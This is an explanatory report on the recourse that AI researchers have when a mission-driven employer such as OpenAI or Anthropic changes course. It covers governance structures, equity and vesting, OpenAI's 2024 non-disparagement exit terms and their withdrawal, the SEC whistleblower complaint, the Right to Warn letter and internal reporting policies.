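# What recourse AI researchers have when a mission-driven employer changes course

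## What researchers are promised and what they can enforce by default

Several leading AI developers say that they exist to make advanced AI safe or beneficial, and they use that aim to recruit researchers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with that aim. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Google, legally an ordinary company, published ethical principles for its AI work in 2018. A mission-driven employer is a company that publicly commits to a purpose beyond profit and uses it to recruit. Researchers sometimes conclude that such an employer has departed from its mission, such as by releasing a model too soon, taking on a military customer or weakening a safety commitment. Their recourse depends on their contracts and pay, who holds legal power over the mission, and whether the company has broken any law.

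### The mission as a recruiting promise

Some of the promises are very strong. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." (A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first.) The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it does. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which protests OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it."

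Anthropic recruits in the same way. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, includes the line "the mission is what we're all here for". Further down, the page lists equity packages, with a one-for-one match on shares that employees donate, up to a quarter of their grant.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in 2026, describes their work there as "much more than a job" and the mission as central to their lives.

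As a legal matter the promises are weak. A court will enforce a promise only if it can tell when someone has broken it, and "benefits all of humanity" gives a judge little to measure. Employers also commonly state in the offer letter that the letter is the whole agreement, which shuts out whatever a founder or a careers page promised beforehand. (Recruitment promises have reached the courts all the same, in the litigation over OpenAI's restructuring.)

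The company can also reword the mission. OpenAI used to tell the US tax authority that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, noted that "safely" was missing from the filing released in November 2025. Gioino (2026) reported that all safety language had been removed from the mission statement. That makes the change sound more sudden than it was, because the mission sentence in the Charter never contained "safely", and the Charter still has a section on long-term safety. But OpenAI did not need the consent of anyone who had joined under the older wording.

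### Who can enforce the mission

Both companies have set up binding legal structures to keep their missions from changing, but most of the people who can enforce those structures are not employees.

OpenAI relies on nonprofit control. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the restructuring on conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors deciding safety and security questions may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release.

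The committee has used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay. The same review notes that Kolter was still the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's, so the nonprofit's board supervises a company board with almost the same members. For a researcher, it matters more that the only parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and OpenAI. Someone who believes that the board let revenue influence a safety decision can write to the attorney general's office and hope it acts, but the memorandum gives that person no legal claim to bring.

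OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name a public benefit in their founding documents. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed in July 2026 that this balancing is a duty. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, contrasts the case with the rule for ordinary companies, whose directors must consider only stockholder wealth.

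The directors' balancing duty is easy to satisfy. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors meet it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares.

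AI researchers are often stockholders, so the ownership threshold for suing matters to them. When OpenAI's restructuring closed, the company valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which puts 2% at roughly $10 billion. No plausible group of researchers could assemble that. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and a few long-serving employees might well hold $2 million of stock together. But they would be suing as owners, so a colleague whose shares had not yet vested could not join them. They would also have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational, not just that the company had changed course.

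Anthropic has also added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how the board works after the listing. The trustees elect three of the seven directors. Other shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, elect another three. The trustees nominate the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent.

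The Trust is a "purpose trust", so its trustees serve a purpose and there are no particular beneficiaries who could take them to court, as there would be in an ordinary trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed it, explains that the power to enforce belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, and that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's listing documents, concludes that the founders and the employees voting together could overrule the Trust. If that is right, employees' votes can help loosen the Trust's hold on the company, although they cannot outvote the founders in an ordinary election of directors.

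### The contract, the shares and the exit papers

Most researchers in the United States are employed at will, which means either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. Unless a statute protects that particular complaint, a manager can dismiss a researcher for arguing too often that a release should wait, without having to show that the researcher did anything wrong.

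Leaving is expensive because these companies pay employees partly in equity (shares or similar units in the company), which they earn in instalments, a process called vesting. Employees normally keep vested equity when they leave. Grants commonly vest over four years with a one-year cliff, a minimum period of service before any equity vests. Under a grant of 4,800 shares on these terms, an employee who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. Twelve months of service earns 1,200 shares, and each further month adds 100. Employees lose any unvested shares whether they resign on principle, take a better offer or are dismissed.

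A rising share price makes this worse, because the company fixed the number of shares when they were worth less. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their $83 offer price in the November listing, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Even vested shares may be hard to sell. A private company has no public market for its stock, so staff often wait for a tender offer, which is a sale the company organises. For example, the company might give employees two weeks to sell up to a set number of vested shares to outside investors at a fixed price. Anyone who misses the window has to wait for another offer, which the company has no general duty to make. A listing gradually removes this dependence on the company. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on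 the first day of trading. OpenAI was still private in September 2026 and was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner.

Three kinds of contract term then limit what a researcher can say or claim:

- A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to disclose the employer's non-public information. A researcher may tell a journalist that the company is moving too fast, but may not hand over the unreleased test results that led her to think so.
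- A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the employer, even with true or public information. A former employee who has signed one cannot publish an essay calling the company careless, even if every fact in it comes from the company's own website.
- A general release is an agreement, usually signed on departure, that gives up legal claims against the employer. A dismissed researcher might accept three months' pay and lose the right to sue over the dismissal.

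Confidentiality obligations usually begin with the job. Employers tend to present the other two terms together in the exit papers, when the employee has the least bargaining power. Until 2024, OpenAI tied them to departing employees' vested equity. Statutes override such terms for some reports to the authorities, but they offer much less protection to someone who wants to persuade the public.

### Leaving, complaining and loyalty

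*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of how people respond when they see an organisation getting worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain to try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyal members put off leaving and try voice first, and their complaints carry more weight if leaving remains a credible threat.

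Hirschman also noticed that exit does not fully work when an organisation's product affects everybody. A member who leaves still has to live with the product, whereas a customer who stops buying a bad car is rid of it. Members may therefore stay for fear that things would get worse without them. A safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world is in that position.

So recruiting on mission should produce employees who complain a lot before they leave. But unvested shares also keep people in their jobs, so an outsider cannot easily tell a loyal researcher from one waiting for next year's vesting date. Loyalty to a mission also differs from loyalty to the company. A researcher who believed Brockman when he said that OpenAI need not be the one to build AGI could leave for a competitor without feeling disloyal.

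In practice, researchers have five main options. An internal complaint is the least demanding and keeps the matter private. It may go to a manager or through an internal reporting channel, a company procedure with rules on who investigates and who is told. A collective letter spreads the risk among its signers, and a public one also puts the company's reputation at stake. A report to an authority, such as a state attorney general, involves someone with the power to investigate. A lawsuit can produce a binding order, but only if the company has violated the researcher's legal rights, and researchers usually have no legal right to enforce the mission itself. The fifth option is to resign. If a researcher leaves quietly, the company may never learn why. A researcher who resigns and criticizes the company publicly makes the objection known, but loses unvested shares and any further access to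 what the company is doing.

### Three situations that look alike from inside

A researcher's legal protection depends heavily on whether the company broke a law, broke its own policy or lawfully changed the policy, even though the difference may hardly matter to a researcher who is disappointed. The law forbids retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm because someone made a report) only when the report is a protected disclosure, meaning that its subject, its recipient and the person making it all fall within the statute.

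Lawbreaking is the easiest of these to cover by statute. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic's is called the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's is called the Frontier Governance Framework. A company that ignores its framework risks a state penalty.

Both companies also have policies that go further, which they treat as voluntary. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risks from its models, its "voluntary safety policy". OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework provides for halting further development once a model reaches certain critical capabilities, while the document OpenAI wrote for SB 53 leaves that out. Training such a model further could therefore breach OpenAI's policy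 without breaching the framework that the state enforces. Within the limits of the statute, the company decides which promises go into each document. A researcher who objected could cite the company's own policy and perhaps use an internal channel made for the purpose. Legal protection would depend on finding a law that the same conduct broke, for instance through a false public statement about compliance.

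Companies can lawfully revise their policies, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Once a company deletes a commitment, it can do what the commitment forbade without violating the policy. A channel for reporting violations then has nothing to investigate, and a statute that protects reports of lawbreaking does not apply. The directors' duty to balance interests leaves them wide discretion over such decisions, and at-will employment lets the company dismiss people who keep objecting. Some laws also protect warnings of grave danger where nobody has broken a rule, but the researcher must then show reason to believe in the danger, not just that the company promised otherwise.

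This is unfortunate for people who joined for the mission, because a company often changes course through a proper decision of its board or management. OpenAI's mission has somewhat more protection than its safety policies. The company cannot amend the mission in its founding document without the nonprofit's written approval. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents, but it does not have to give staff the same notice.

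## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Many companies instead pay departing employees for such a promise.

### How the terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which give the holder a claim on the company's future profits. Many employees received more of their pay in units than in salary. They could sell vested units only in OpenAI's tender offers.

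New OpenAI employees agreed in writing to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving. If they missed the deadline, OpenAI could cancel their units, including vested ones. A general release normally only waives legal claims, so few people thought much about this term when they joined.

The document OpenAI sent them when they resigned went much further. It contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date, a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff and an obligation to settle disputes in private arbitration. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that tries to identify who had signed, quotes some of the wording. Employees promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", so they could not tell anyone why they had gone quiet. Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. The non-disparagement clause covered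 derogatory statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Careful technical criticism might have fallen outside that, but the published wording has no exception for true statements.

The post estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed. That figure is probably too high, since several people on its first list replied that they never had. Its main concern was former employees who had moved into AI policy or safety evaluation, where a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would be a serious conflict of interest.

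Employees often had much less than 60 days to decide. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents. In two of the cases she reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week, but the deadline did not change. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

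Most people signed. After one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers. He would have kept the units but had no practical way to sell them unless OpenAI listed its shares.

The founding documents of Aestas, the company OpenAI had set up to manage employees' equity, let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero and decide who could take part in tender offers. OpenAI could also buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

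The buy-back power alarmed unit holders because they had to report each grant to the US tax authority as worth $0 when they received it. They asked whether OpenAI could now take the units for nothing. The fear may have been exaggerated. Units of this kind normally share only in growth after the grant, so a value of zero on the first day is ordinary and doesn't indicate the price years later. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a sale at $0.

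Former employees who did sign still sold their equity on worse terms than current staff. In at least two tender offers they could sell up to $2 million of units, against $10 million for current staff, and they typically sold months later. People who had gone to work for competitors could not join the tender offer and had to sell in separate private transactions. OpenAI said the law obliges it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which had included detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. That is a reasonable ground for treating competitors' staff separately, but it does not explain why a former employee who had retired or joined a university should have a lower limit.

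### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox reports

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety" and put more time and money into guarding against AI's risks. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers. He was prepared to lose all his vested equity, which made up the vast majority of his net worth. He said in a New York Times report, carried by the NZ Herald, that it was worth about $1.7 million.

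He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, but he could give his opinion of OpenAI and say publicly that he had refused to sign an exit agreement. Anyone who had signed one was forbidden to mention it. He later helped organise an open letter calling for protection for AI employees who warn about risks.

The terms became widely known on 17 May 2024, when *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described them. Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said the provision should never have been in the company's documents and that he was embarrassed by it, and he wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

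Piper's second article, on 22 May, set this apology beside the signatures on the documents:

- Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a separation letter telling the employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement containing the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses.
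- Altman had signed the Aestas documents on 10 April 2023, including the passages on cancelling equity and excluding people from tender offers.

Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month before the news broke. Vox asked how the clauses could have entered the Aestas documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the signatures to suggest that Altman did know, but they are weak evidence because chief executives may sign long corporate documents without reading them closely. It is harder to believe that nobody senior knew, because a letter Kwon had signed stated the 60-day condition in plain language, and OpenAI's representatives were citing the risk to equity in emails to departing staff that same spring.

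Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity may well be true, but it is little evidence of whether departing employees felt pressured to sign, because the company would never need to cancel any equity if nearly everyone signed.

### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of the first article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company sent former employees a memo on 23 May promising that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Under that promise, Kokotajlo did not have to give up the $1.7 million. OpenAI also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to a statement that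 Quartz published.

In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. If OpenAI had released only the employee, it would still have been bound by its own promise. OpenAI did not name the people who had mutual clauses. They were probably a few senior figures, which is awkward because senior people tend to know the most about how a company makes its decisions.

The release was also less straightforward than the announcement suggested. Former employees compared their emails under the *Canaries* post and found that the wording differed. One email released its recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. OpenAI told another recipient that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention that could change. A third person pointed out that the agreement could be amended only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email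 from the company was unclear.

One former employee wanted to announce that OpenAI had released him from his agreement, then realised that the secrecy clause still forbade him to reveal that the agreement existed. He asked the company for permission and got it, but others may not have thought to ask. People who had signed before 2019, when OpenAI had no equity to threaten them with, did not always receive a release email, though they could get a release by requesting one.

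None of this dealt with tender offers. In late May, a former employee wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would exclude people from tender offers "under any circumstances", and he had received no reply two weeks later. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described a document OpenAI circulated in June that changed its tender offer rules. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and former employees working at competitors could take part on the same terms as other former employees. OpenAI would no longer enforce the forced buy-back and would rewrite its equity documents to reflect this. Current employees would still sell first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

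That preference mattered six months later, in a tender offer. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that in December 2024 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock from holders who were eligible to sell $2 billion. Every eligible current employee could sell up to $10 million. Former employees had the same nominal limit but were guaranteed only $2 million. This was an improvement, since $2 million had previously been their maximum, but "equal" treatment still depended on how many of their former colleagues wanted to sell.

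### The terms in 2025 and 2026

The current wording of OpenAI's exit papers does not seem to be public, but later tender offers suggest that the company kept its promise to let former staff sell their shares. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, with a limit of $30 million each, according to Allocations' *OpenAI tender offer explained*, which summarises press reports.

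In July 2026, researcher Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months. The next morning he posted that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell if they could. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he held about $700,000 of vested equity, which he could not sell until after OpenAI's stock market listing and the lock-up period that bars insiders from selling after a listing. The usual one-year vesting cliff cannot have applied to him. Under the old terms, a post like that could have put his equity at risk, and Ho discussed it with a reporter the same day. He was talking about the share price, though, and an employee who accused OpenAI of hiding a dangerous test result would be a harder test of the new policy. Even with nobody threatening to take his equity away, Ho still had a financial stake in the company's success.

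### Anthropic's severance clauses and the ordinary case for them

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, with much less money at stake. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, described its practice in July 2024, after people began asking about it publicly. He said Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June. Anyone who had signed one could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce it against a person raising safety concerns.

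McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose the non-disparagement clause. One former employee disputed this, replying that the agreement explicitly forbade any mention of its existence or terms. Anthropic then clarified that it was not denying having offered secret clauses, and it released that person from the whole agreement. Like OpenAI, it said it would keep honouring mutual agreements. Anthropic disclosed its secret non-disparagement clauses about two months after OpenAI's similar terms had caused a scandal.

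But severance pay is normally money that the employee is not owed. Companies usually offer it to people they dismiss or lay off, and at least one person who left Anthropic in 2023 reported never receiving such an agreement. Someone who declined the offer lost a few weeks' or months' extra pay but kept their shares.

Companies have a decent business case for such clauses. Dismissals are often bitter, and the employee may know only part of the story. If a dismissed engineer writes that the company fired her for raising concerns, the company may be unable to answer without revealing colleagues' complaints about her or inviting a lawsuit. Paying severance in exchange for these clauses protects the company from a legal claim and from a public quarrel in which it cannot properly defend itself. Keeping the amount secret also stops the next person from using it as a starting point in negotiations.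 For these reasons, lawyers' standard severance templates commonly contain both clauses.

This reasoning does not extend to OpenAI's old exit terms. Someone who resigns amicably has no dispute to settle. Outsiders also have little interest in a private quarrel over a dismissal, but when a company says its work could endanger humanity, they have reason to want its former researchers' opinions.

### What refusing to sign costs

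An example with invented figures shows how these arrangements differ. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and leaves with $1.5 million in vested equity and $900,000 in unvested equity. She loses the unvested equity either way, so it does not affect the comparison.

| Terms | What she loses by refusing | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's old terms, if the company carries out the threat to cancel | $1.5 million | None of her equity |
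| An ordinary severance offer of three months' pay | $75,000 | $1.5 million of vested equity |
| OpenAI's revised terms | $0 | $1.5 million of vested equity, and access to tender offers |

She might reasonably have doubted that OpenAI would carry out its threat to cancel her equity. But if she thought there was even a 10% chance, her expected loss was $150,000, twice the severance payment. The threat outweighed the severance offer if she put the probability above 5%. Expected loss also understates the risk for someone whose savings are nearly all in one company, because she could lose almost everything.

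OpenAI's fallback threat was to shut her out of tender offers. She would still have held $1.5 million of units, but if their value had halved before she could sell them elsewhere, she would have lost $750,000 that a colleague who signed could have taken in cash.

### Would the clauses have held up?

No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's agreements. The company withdrew the clauses in 2024, and disputes would have gone to private arbitration anyway. In a comment on the *Canaries* post, one former employee reported legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. There are good arguments for that view, but several of the protections people cite are narrower than they sound.

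The best argument against the agreement is that it gave the employee nothing new in return for signing. A contract requires consideration, meaning each side must give something in return for the other's promise. In California, where OpenAI is based, a benefit that someone is already entitled to generally does not count. The agreement named the employee's own vested equity as the consideration. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

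On joining, employees had agreed to sign a general release if they wanted to keep their vested units, but they had not seen its terms. OpenAI could have replied that the units had therefore never been theirs unconditionally. A general release is usually a waiver of legal claims, and on that reading employees owed OpenAI the waiver but had never agreed to lifelong silence. If OpenAI could instead put anything it liked into the release, employees held their "vested" units only for as long as the company chose, and a court would be reluctant to read the contract that way.

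California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, also limits what a separation agreement can forbid. Such an agreement cannot stop a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including anything the person has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. A non-disparagement clause that restricts talk about workplace conditions must state this exception. The law would help a researcher who had seen fraud or discrimination, but it would do little for one who thought the company was taking reckless but lawful risks, which is the more common complaint in this field.

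The same law requires employers to tell departing staff that they may consult a lawyer and to give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may well have been lawful, since seven calendar days normally include five business days. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider a release of age-discrimination claims.

California's ban on non-compete agreements gave former employees another possible argument. Lawyers who spoke to CNBC thought OpenAI risked litigation by treating former employees at competitors less favourably in share sales. One called the practice "undue pressure". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, was more sceptical, saying private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over sales of their equity.

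Federal labour law offers less reliable help. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a case involving a Michigan hospital, the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering employees a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 but did not endorse the Board's wider change to the law. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the ruling. The ruling was still in place at the end of 2025 because the Board had lacked enough members to decide cases for most of the year, but a Board with a different majority can overturn it.

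At most, the ruling protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. It excludes supervisors, so it would not protect a senior researcher who manages a team. A junior researcher who warned about AI's danger to the public would have to connect that warning to working conditions to be protected.

An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet, because few will risk a lawsuit to find out whether it is valid. It is uncertain how much OpenAI's clause did this. A former employee who had gone to work at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote that financial penalties had never affected any of their decisions, and that the agreement had always seemed to allow reasonable, factual criticism. This person had still held back from criticising AI companies, but for reasons that OpenAI's reversal did not remove: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over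 research partners and colleagues, and a wish to remain a neutral expert.

### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint to the SEC

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, applies directly to agreements of this kind. It forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anybody. In 2015 it penalised KBR, an engineering company, over a confidentiality statement although it knew of no employee whom the wording had deterred. It has also applied the rule to private companies, so being privately held did not exempt OpenAI.

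The rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities. A researcher who believed that OpenAI had misled investors about its safety testing could use it, but it would not help someone who believed that the company was honestly and openly moving too fast, or anyone who wanted to publish an essay. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so a former employee cannot sue under it for damages.

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the SEC in June 2024 and sent a seven-page follow-up letter on 1 July, which The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to waive the financial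 awards Congress created for whistleblowers. If the allegations are accurate, these terms were more serious than the threat to equity, because they would have blocked the kind of disclosure that federal law most clearly protects.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to review every OpenAI agreement with a non-disclosure clause, make the company tell past and current staff of their right to report, and fine it for each improper agreement. They argued that the SEC should still act despite the May reforms, because it had sanctioned KBR even after KBR agreed to correct its wording. Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint. On 1 August he wrote to Altman (Grassley, 2024) asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He asked for answers within two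 weeks.

No penalty or other outcome of the SEC complaint is publicly known. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reported that the SEC had responded to the whistleblowers but that it was unclear whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC normally keeps its inquiries confidential, so it may have investigated the agreements and closed the matter without announcing it. OpenAI itself made all the changes that former employees can point to, in the five weeks after Piper's first article and before anyone outside the SEC is known to have heard of the complaint.

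## Reporting channels and Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

After OpenAI dropped its exit terms, former employees could criticise the company but still owed it confidentiality. On 4 June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and eleven other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked for much more than the freedom to criticise.

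### The Right to Warn letter

Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab), and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Nanda was the only current employee of an AI company to give his name. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

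The signers argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have little obligation to share it. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let them raise a problem only with the company that may be ignoring it. Ordinary whistleblower law does not solve this because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signers. In 2024, if a researcher found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen and the company released it anyway, the release might have been reckless but legal.

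They asked AI companies for four promises:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
- It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
- It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns about its technology with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
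- It will not retaliate against current or former employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last promise is the most demanding for a company, and the signers limited it. They agreed that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go public. A company could therefore weaken the case for leaking by building a good channel that also reached people outside the company.

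### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. In October it became the first leading AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing rules, the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). Employees and contractors could report concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The policy banned retaliation for good-faith reports, even if they turned out to be unfounded, and forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter.

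But OpenAI promised an investigation only for alleged misconduct, such as a breach of the law or the employee handbook. It listed AI safety as a subject for reports only where someone had violated a law or a company policy. Complaints about the company's strategy, product launches or "general direction" went to the teams responsible for them.

In January 2026 OpenAI replaced this with its 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which treats "AI Safety Concerns" as a separate category. The category covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, gaps in the launch process and weak protection against known misuse. A concern qualifies even if nobody has broken a rule, so OpenAI has addressed much of the signers' complaint about whistleblower law, at least inside the company.

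OpenAI handles these concerns differently from misconduct, though. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. An investigator then collects documents and interviews the people involved, and the reporter normally gets an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can take the matter to senior leadership, to an internal safety group or to the safety committee of the company's board. It can also conclude that the appropriate people have already decided. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. (An intentional violation of an AI safety policy still counts as misconduct.)

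There is a reasonable case for this, because safety decisions often involve judgement about uncertain risks, and a researcher who loses an argument about a release has not necessarily uncovered wrongdoing. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear that broad whistleblowing rights would make their companies unmanageable. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it in good faith, with sound reasoning and real debate. But a researcher may accept that the right executives had all the facts and still think they gave too much weight to revenue, a question Compliance has not been instructed to decide.

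OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata of anonymous reports made through the Integrity Line, and it can exchange messages with reporters without learning who they are. This protects someone less if they are reporting an experiment that only three people know about, because the report's contents could identify them. Reports do not go directly to the board, and its safety committee hears of a concern only if Compliance thinks that is appropriate.

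The ban on retaliation is broadly written. It covers subtle treatment such as isolating someone, and managers who break it can lose their jobs. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and companies accused of retaliation often say they were managing performance.

Staff may also go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first, and OpenAI points them to the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. But OpenAI lists media leaks among the kinds of misconduct that colleagues should report. When it announced the new policy, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cited national security. So it has not accepted the letter's fourth promise, and no independent expert body receives safety concerns under its policy.

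The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, had reviewed the 2024 policy and discussed its findings with OpenAI's leadership. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) concludes that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of the group's thirteen recommendations, including three of the five the group considered critical. AIWI may not deserve all the credit, because OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the findings arrived.

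AIWI still found no right of appeal, no published figures on how the system performs and little detail on how independent Compliance is from the legal team and executives. It also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable where no statute backs it, since at-will employment normally leaves management free to dismiss people. It advises anyone at any AI company who has a high-stakes concern to see an independent lawyer before using an internal channel. Company lawyers who receive a report have a duty to the company, not to the person who made it.

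### Anthropic's line for policy breaches

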